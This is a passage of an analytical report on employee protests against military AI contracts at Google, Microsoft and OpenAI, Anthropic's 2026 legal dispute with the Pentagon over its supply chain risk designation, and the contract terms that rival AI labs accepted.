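The military lost little when Google left Project Maven. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, military staff kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, and another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Microsoft had begun working on Maven in 2019, and Amazon followed in 2020. Data Center Dynamics put the value of their contracts at about $30 million and $20 million, respectively.

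Palantir, a data analytics company, benefited most and became Project Maven's main industry partner. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make Palantir's Maven platform a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the defense budget.

Microsoft and Amazon openly defended military work. Days after Google left the JEDI competition, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said his company would and should continue to support the Pentagon (Vanian, 2018). He told a defense conference in 2019 that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon (Defense News, 2019). Microsoft and Amazon both had a commercial interest in this view because they dominated government cloud sales and were competing for JEDI.

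Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Microsoft response* (2018) that the people who defend the United States should have its best technology, and that Microsoft would pursue its ethical concerns about AI weapons through the democratic process. He argued that a company that left the market would have less influence over how the military used new technology. Employees who objected could ask to work on something else.

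Smith's offer to reassign objectors respected their consciences and also made protest less disruptive. A company that reassigns an engineer keeps both the engineer and the contract, so the objection affects the project only if too few others are willing to do the work.

### Microsoft's HoloLens letter

In February 2019, Microsoft employees protested against the company's contract to supply the US Army with a version of HoloLens, a headset that overlays digital images on the wearer's surroundings. The Army planned to add thermal imaging and weapons targeting, and the contract referred to increasing soldiers' "lethality". "We did not sign up to develop weapons", the protesters wrote in an open letter quoted by The Washington Times (2019). They asked Microsoft to cancel the contract and give them a say in how customers used their work.

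Tesi's *Nadella*, a mailing-list copy of an Ars Technica article, puts the number of signers at about 250. Microsoft replied in a statement, published by GeekWire, that cited Smith's post of the previous October and repeated the commitment to supply the military. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies". Microsoft kept the contract and later won a $22 billion deal for 120,000 headsets.

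Several differences between the two protests could explain their different results. Google's letter had about 16 times as many signers as Microsoft's. Google had also long avoided most military work, so the protesters could accuse it of abandoning its own values, whereas Microsoft had sold to the Pentagon for decades. Microsoft's managers had stated their position four months before the letter appeared, so retreating would have meant publicly reversing themselves. Google's managers, by contrast, had never defended the Maven contract in public, and the protesters had caught them concealing it.

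### Whether Google's retreat spread

Employees at other companies followed the example set at Google, but no major competitor in government cloud computing adopted a similar ban on weapons work, and two competitors took over parts of Project Maven after Google left. Apple did end its new subsidiary's part in Maven, but it made no public commitment that others could copy, and it had little defense business to lose.

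Microsoft and Amazon were already selling to the military and had never claimed to value the limit Google adopted, so their contracts do not show that Google's retreat made its rivals less careful. In the invented example of five firms, they resemble firm E, which signs regardless of what the others do. Their contracts are evidence that Google could be replaced and that its example did not persuade companies with a different view of their responsibilities.

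Fear of punishment also doesn't explain why no rival followed Google. Its decision angered some people in Washington, but the Pentagon did not blacklist the company. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the Pentagon valued all its relationships with companies involved in Maven, according to Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. Rivals could see that a company might leave a military project and remain welcome as a supplier, and they still chose to stay. A court victory for Anthropic may therefore win over fewer rivals than the threshold models suggest, unless those rivals already value Anthropic's limits.

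Smith and Nadella also disputed whether suppliers should set a shared ban on weapons work at all, rather than whether HoloLens fell outside one. They argued that a company should not withhold technology from an elected government. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect this kind of dispute to weaken a norm more than an argument over what counts as a weapon.

Some members of the Maven team thought Google's restraint had done harm. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, one of them wrote that the victims would have lived if resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Nobody can check that claim, and Kraus considers the overall effect of automated warfare on civilian deaths unclear. The objection to refusals is still serious, because better image recognition could spare some civilians, even if faster targeting also leads commanders to order more strikes.

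### How the restraint ended

Google's return to defense work began within the limits of its principles. It hired a director from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board in 2020 and signed a cybersecurity contract with the Defense Innovation Unit. In December 2022 it won a share of the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). The Pentagon had divided the work among several suppliers, as Google had wanted in 2018. Google still could not control everything the military would do on its cloud, but this no longer stopped it from taking part.

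Other AI developers then relaxed their own limits. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons. Meta's terms had prohibited military uses of Llama, its family of downloadable models, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for US defense agencies and their contractors. The same month, Palantir announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. Claude later powered the language features of the Maven Smart System, the platform that grew out of the project Google had left.

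By 2026, even Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms, was doing work that the Maven protesters had wanted Google to reject. Its business included supplying software for military targeting. Its two exclusions were an attempt to limit that business, not a return to the older idea that an AI company should stay out of warfare.

In February 2025, Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, completing the change at the company where it had begun. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, the executives who announced the new principles, cited a global competition for AI leadership in Google's *Responsible AI* and said that democracies should lead it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, criticized the change as a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

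Hassabis and Manyika gave reasons for supporting national security but did not mention the pledge they were dropping. The omission suggests that they either no longer felt bound by it or preferred not to remind readers of it.

No public confrontation with the government preceded these changes, so neither punishment nor a rival's refusal can explain them. The technology had become more useful to the military, most visibly during the war in Ukraine. From 2022, US forces used Maven to identify possible Russian targets, and once shared 267 of them in a day. Helping a country resist an invasion was also easier to defend to employees than a secret program of drone surveillance. Competition with China, the money on offer and a new US administration may all have contributed too, and the order of events is not enough to separate the effects of these causes.

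### The letters of 2026

In late February 2026, as the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". It had more than 200 signatures on February 27, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 1,000 when TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Most of the signers worked at Google.

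In an open letter supporting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employees asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. They thought the Pentagon was dividing the companies by making each one fear that another would give in.

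The signers were in effect treating the dispute as an assurance game, in which each party will cooperate if it expects the others to, and trying to provide that assurance. But employees could show only what they wanted, not commit their employers to it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed.

More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same two limits on its Gemini models, The Decoder reported. Worker groups also called on Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's terms and disclose more about their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*.

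In March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's challenge to its supply chain risk designation. They warned that punishing a leading US developer would damage the country's competitiveness in AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit their employers to anything. Still, a chief scientist publicly helping a direct competitor in court is a stronger signal than an anonymous signature on a petition.

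At least one senior OpenAI employee resigned over the company's agreement: Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work since November 2024. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She objected partly to how quickly the company had decided.

After protests by staff and customers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it, without offering to give up the contract. Employees may have had some influence, but customers were leaving at the same time, and nobody outside the company can say which mattered more.

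In April 2026, while Google was negotiating to put Gemini on classified networks, more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. The signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind. Bloomberg first reported the letter on April 27, in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026).

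The signers wanted to rule out all classified work because Google could not monitor it. The military keeps classified networks physically separate from the public internet, so Google would not see what users asked Gemini or what they did with the answers. Greene had already conceded in 2018 that Google could not control the "downstream use" of its technology.

Google signed the agreement within about a week. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement, publicly called it "shameful".

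| Protest | What employees wanted | Signers | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | An end to Maven and a ban on building warfare technology | More than 4,000 | Let the contract lapse and adopted narrower limits |
| Microsoft, 2019 | Cancellation of the HoloLens contract | About 250 | Kept the contract |
| Google and OpenAI, February 2026 | A joint refusal of mass surveillance and autonomous killing | Nearly 1,000 | OpenAI signed and then promised changes; Google signed later |
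| Google, April 2026 | No classified military work | About 600, later about 1,000 | Signed within about a week |

### Why employees had less leverage

The simplest explanation is that fewer people protested. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and more than twice that number by 2026. Nearly 5 percent of the workforce signed the Maven letter, and about half a percent signed the April 2026 letter. The 2026 signers were unusually senior, but Google could expect to replace or ignore them more easily than a movement spread across the whole company.

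The small number of signatures may understate the opposition. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards restricted internal communication, closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. A Google DeepMind researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the letter or the contract, because the company had announced neither the negotiations nor the agreement. A third of the April signers asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. No one can tell how many other employees kept quiet out of fear, did not know, or supported the deal.

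Layoffs made protest riskier. The former employee thought that cost-cutting across the industry had left staff with less leverage, and that managers hoped AI might replace some engineers. A programmer who resigned from Google in 2018 could expect to find another well-paid job quickly, but by 2026 this was less certain, at least for people without rare skills.

Leading AI researchers, by contrast, still seem to be very hard for labs to replace, since Meta reportedly offered a few of them pay packages worth more than $100 million in 2025. But this helps a protest only if the researchers are prepared to leave, and signing a letter does not show that they are. Google could reasonably guess that most signers would stay, and after the agreement the DeepMind researcher mainly hoped for more transparency about such contracts.

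Anthropic's refusal may have strengthened this bargaining power by giving objectors at other labs somewhere to go, which makes their threats to resign more believable. But if the researchers who care most about usage limits do move to Anthropic, the staff who remain at its rivals will be more comfortable with military work. Each departure would then put some pressure on the rival at the time but reduce opposition to its next contract.

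Google could also point out in 2026 that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did as well. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Maven protesters faced the same argument about Microsoft and Amazon in 2018 and won. Being the exception had also become riskier. In 2018 Google gave up a $9 million contract and its hopes for much more, but the Pentagon remained willing to buy from it. By the time of the 2026 decision, the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and refusing could have endangered a far larger government business for Google.

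This is some of the better evidence that punishing one company discourages others, but it is not conclusive. Google was already moving steadily toward more military work and might well have signed without any threat. It had dropped its pledge a year before the dispute, and by March 2026 it was providing Gemini agents to the Pentagon's unclassified workforce of three million.

Job seekers could put pressure on companies by refusing to apply. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six factors that matter in a job. Two thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among the final-year students and recent graduates, 48 percent had no concern about the military using their work, while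 30 percent were concerned or strongly concerned.

Among survey respondents who had applied to a company despite objecting to something it did, only 55 percent said that learning about its record would make them less likely to apply. Many of the others said that they needed the money or that the company would hire someone else anyway. Executives similarly justify signing a contract by saying that a rival would otherwise take it. Some US respondents had no objection and said that they would be proud to serve the country through their work.

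Abdalla and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to represent computer science students. Most of the final-year students and graduates were Canadian, and all were volunteers looking for work in a poor job market. Their answers are weak evidence about established AI researchers, who have much more choice of employer. But the answers do suggest that a lab that accepts military work can still fill its junior positions.

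Respondents also underestimated how many others shared their doubts. They guessed that 17 percent of people in their field were concerned about military uses of their work, but 30 percent said they were. In the blue-green experiment, a poll that corrected this kind of misjudgment helped most groups change their norm. An anonymous staff poll on military contracts might therefore reveal more opposition than an open letter does, because employees could answer without giving managers their names or using a mailing list to find one another. It could also reveal that most employees support the contracts.

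## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the penalties that followed

The Google and OpenAI employees who signed letters in February 2026 were reacting to a dispute that began in private the previous autumn. Anthropic's lawsuits later put much of it on the public record. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Judge Rita Lin set out a history that both sides largely accepted, although they disagreed about what it meant.

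### From approved supplier to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version made for national security work, in March 2025, and in July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

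In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. The company gave up most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth extended the demand beyond Anthropic. In a memorandum section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

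Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Lin found these private negotiations consistently respectful. In public, Amodei published an essay calling for a hard line against AI abuses within democracies, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

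When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

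### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon saw the dispute as being about who commands the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said that the president and the American people would decide the military's course, "not unelected tech executives". He demanded access to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, which would require the military to follow the law but not a supplier's own rules.

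As a practical example, Michael said that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier's approval.

Joel Thayer of AFPI, a conservative think tank that supported the government in court, accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a stronger argument than the president's complaint about a "woke company", because a military that has built its systems around one model cannot replace it quickly.

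The Pentagon also questioned whether it could rely on Anthropic after an executive at the company asked a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the appeals court's opinion. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the penalties that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

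### Anthropic's case

In the negotiations, Anthropic argued, as Amodei later did in public, that the law on surveillance lags behind AI and that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

In a January 15 email, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic added in its court filings that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose.

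A Pentagon official could reply that the military tests each model before deploying it and is used to judging whether a weapon is reliable enough. Anthropic's knowledge of its own model is a good reason to warn a customer but less clearly a reason to overrule one. This objection does not apply to the surveillance limit, because the people at risk are citizens who have no say in the contract.

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere, so the disagreement over terms could have ended with a canceled contract and a new supplier. The lawsuits are mostly about why it did not end that way.

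### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told all military contractors, suppliers and partners to end any commercial activity with Anthropic.

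Civilian agencies complied quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, the Treasury ended its use within a week, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorize it. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written the day before. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the determination that day, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

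### Why two courts heard the case

The Pentagon used two statutes to exclude Anthropic. Section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

*Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that FASCSA lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Congress gave no other court the power to hear these petitions, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The case in Washington challenged the FASCSA order. The case in California challenged the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors.

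Lin sided with Anthropic on March 26 and suspended all three measures before her while the case continued. According to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026), she called it an "Orwellian notion" that an American company could be branded a potential adversary for disagreeing with the government. Her injunction neither required the Pentagon to buy Claude nor stopped it from lawfully changing suppliers.

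Two weeks later, on April 8, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA order in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a military conflict. They also thought the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" and agreed to hear it quickly. The ruling left the FASCSA exclusion in force while a very similar one was suspended.

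### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

On August 27 Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She noted that the Pentagon had worked with the company for two years with the two limits in place and had recorded no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The penalties came one day after Amodei's statement. In his memorandum, Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

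Lin also found the Pentagon's technical argument unsupported. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that deployed models do not change, that it has no access to them, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no rebuttal. Later in the case, it argued only that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, a risk she considered no greater for Claude than for any other company's model.

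The designation failed under section 3252 as well. Lin read the statute as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Hegseth had also asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but there was no sign that officials had considered one. The government conceded that his ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

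Lin did rule for the government on whether the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision and the dissent

The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). They did not consider Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models decisive, because the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon cannot use the old one forever.

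The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but concluded that the company was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for that advocacy.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the statute as requiring subversive and deceptive acts because it lists manipulation alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. She did not think Congress meant it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

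| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary" | FASCSA, on manipulation by "any person" |
| Need for a hostile motive | Yes | No |
| Reason for the penalty | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process, because nothing was urgent | Allowed because of urgency, and any error did no harm |
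| Less intrusive measures | No evidence that officials considered any | A "clean break" was acceptable |

This disagreement comes partly from differences between the statutes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the judges also reached opposite conclusions on speech and due process, where they applied the same constitutional protections to nearly the same events. Lin also reviewed two measures that were not before the D.C. Circuit, the president's order and the ban on contractors, which contained the most openly hostile language.

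On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and had excused him from the advance notice that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled by November 20. Morse predicted that day that it would grant the request, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The FASCSA exclusion stays in force until the court acts. The government had also appealed Lin's injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

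### The cost of refusing

The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and the penalties threatened a much larger loss. Anthropic told Lin's court that if all the penalties stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least two billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the agreement's maximum annual value. A company seeking an injunction has reason to give a high estimate, but the government did not rebut the figure.

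The damage Anthropic documented was smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Defense contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. In April, the D.C. Circuit's judges wrote that the extent of Anthropic's financial harm was "not fully clear", according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

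It is unclear which contracts the company lost. The April panel said the Pentagon had terminated its contracts with Anthropic, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The government later argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The two statements may refer to different agencies.

Anthropic kept growing, and the government cited April and June reports of its rising revenue, along with an increase in its valuation, as proof that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March. She was right that growth under an injunction does not show what the full penalties would have done. But a rival that wants to know how refusing would affect it in practice needs to know what happens when courts are involved,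 and Anthropic survived comfortably under those conditions.

The company also kept some government work. In April it announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and briefed officials at several agencies. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House staff on April 17. According to press reports cited by Lin, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so at least one part of the department apparently wanted Anthropic's newest product while the Pentagon was defending the company's exclusion in court.

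The split rulings left Anthropic unable to enter new defense contracts, Axios reported in May, and the September decision extended that restriction indefinitely. Anthropic may also lose customers outside the Pentagon as a result. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that sells to both military and civilian customers may find it simpler to use one model for everything.

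### What a rival's lawyer would conclude

Under Lin's ruling, the government may stop buying from a lab that refuses the same terms, but it may not bar the lab from unrelated business because it criticized officials. The lab would still face legal bills and weeks of damage before a judge could step in. Anthropic waited 27 days for its injunction, and a smaller company with a larger share of its revenue at stake might not have held out.

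Under Lin's reasoning, it also matters whether a lab refuses publicly. She concluded that the government probably would have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it publicly, because officials objected to the publicity more than to the contract terms. If so, a lab that refuses in private is less likely to provoke a penalty. It would also have a weaker free speech claim if the government penalized it anyway, and its rivals would learn nothing from its refusal.

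The D.C. Circuit's decision makes refusal much riskier. A lab that declines one term in one contract could lose its place in the Pentagon's whole supply chain, including work as a subcontractor. Neither good faith nor having told everyone about its limits would be a defense. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

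Signing would not entirely remove the risk of designation. Every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's definition of manipulation could also apply to a lab that had accepted "any lawful use." In the California case, the government said that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, and Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company. In practice, though, the Pentagon has used the designation against a lab that refused its terms and not against those that signed.

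Technology suppliers outside AI were also concerned. In TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026), four industry groups argued that the Pentagon was using national security as a pretext in a commercial disagreement, and that this endangered other companies' ability to sell to the government. One of the groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, later warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling had increased contractors' uncertainty.

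The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reproduces the D.C. Circuit docket, which lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former judges, former military leaders, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and OpenAI and Google employees. No competing AI lab filed one there in its own name, whereas Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon all signed a brief supporting Apple in 2016. The labs may have chosen not to file because they feared the Pentagon, had their own contracts with it, or preferred to let trade groups speak for them.

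Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She thought the purpose was deterrence, presumably of other AI companies and defense contractors. This closely matches the chain-store model, in which a chain accepts a loss in one town to discourage competitors elsewhere. However, her finding concerns what officials intended and does not show that the example changed any rival's decision.

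In the five-firm hypothetical, Lin's ruling lowers the punishment, and the D.C. Circuit's decision restores much of it. That decision also weakens the assumption that companies that refuse share the punishment, since the Pentagon could issue separate orders against each one. Their remaining protection is practical, because the military needs a model from some lab and cannot exclude every leading lab at once.

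A lab with no defense business has the least to fear because it has no Pentagon revenue to lose. A lab whose model is already part of military systems is the most exposed, since the majority upheld the exclusion on the ground that Claude's "continued integration" was a risk. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a lab to settle its usage limits before signing its first classified contract, and to turn the contract down if the Pentagon won't accept them.

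## What rival AI companies agreed to after the refusal

By the end of April 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that had not reached a new agreement with the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). xAI, OpenAI and Google had all accepted the clause that Anthropic refused. Their contracts differ, however, and at least two mention mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude.

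Outsiders have seen only fragments of these contracts. OpenAI published a few paragraphs of its contract but did not respond when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific language. The Information, a technology news site, reported some of Google's wording from an unnamed source. The Intercept also sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, which it described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The pages cover the agreements that four labs signed in July 2025 and later changes to them, but only OpenAI's contract is for classified networks.

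### The terms in order of signing

xAI signed first. On February 23, three days before Amodei's public refusal, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. OpenAI followed on February 27, hours after the government announced its penalties against Anthropic, and made an amendment public on March 2. Google signed at 4 p.m. on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), on the day its employees sent their letter against classified work.

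On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. The announcement also covered OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) lists these seven companies but not Oracle, another of the Pentagon's cloud suppliers.

| Company and date | Permitted uses | Wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons | Does the limit bind? | Who controls the safety filters? | What is public |
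|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, by February 23 | "All lawful use" | None known | No known limit | Unknown | Press reports |
| OpenAI, February 27 | "All lawful purposes" | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; no independent control of weapons where existing rules require a human | Yes, but it mostly repeats existing law and policy | OpenAI, by its own account | A few paragraphs and a redacted contract |
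| OpenAI's amendment, March 2 | Unchanged | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data; nothing new on weapons | Probably, though lawyers dispute how far | Unchanged | Two sentences |
| Google, April 27 | "Any lawful government purpose" | "Not intended for" either use without appropriate human oversight | Probably not | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request | Leaked excerpts |
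| Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection, May 1 | "Lawful operational use" | None published | Unknown | Unknown | A Pentagon announcement |

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

The excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the model "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The limits that follow are narrower than the company's summary of them.

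OpenAI summarizes its weapons limit as a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract forbids the model to "independently direct" such weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing where no rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. The contract also cites a January 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing before the military deploys AI in autonomous systems. A weapon that passes the tests would satisfy that requirement.

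OpenAI's third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions, has the same structure. The company cites "social credit" systems as an example of what it wants to prevent, but the clause covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a human.

The original text's surveillance terms required the Pentagon to handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and other authorities. They also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons, a legal term that roughly means citizens and permanent residents. A government lawyer could argue that monitoring under any internal procedure is constrained. The phrase "private information" was also weak, because it might not cover location records, browsing histories or financial data that anyone can buy from a broker.

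A clause that forbids only what is already illegal adds little to "any lawful use". OpenAI responds that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules. Freezing the rules this way would be a real addition, but in the published excerpt only the weapons directive is dated to a particular version, while the statutes are cited by the years Congress first passed them. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an analysis by a procurement law scholar, concludes that nobody can assess how the freeze works without the full agreement.

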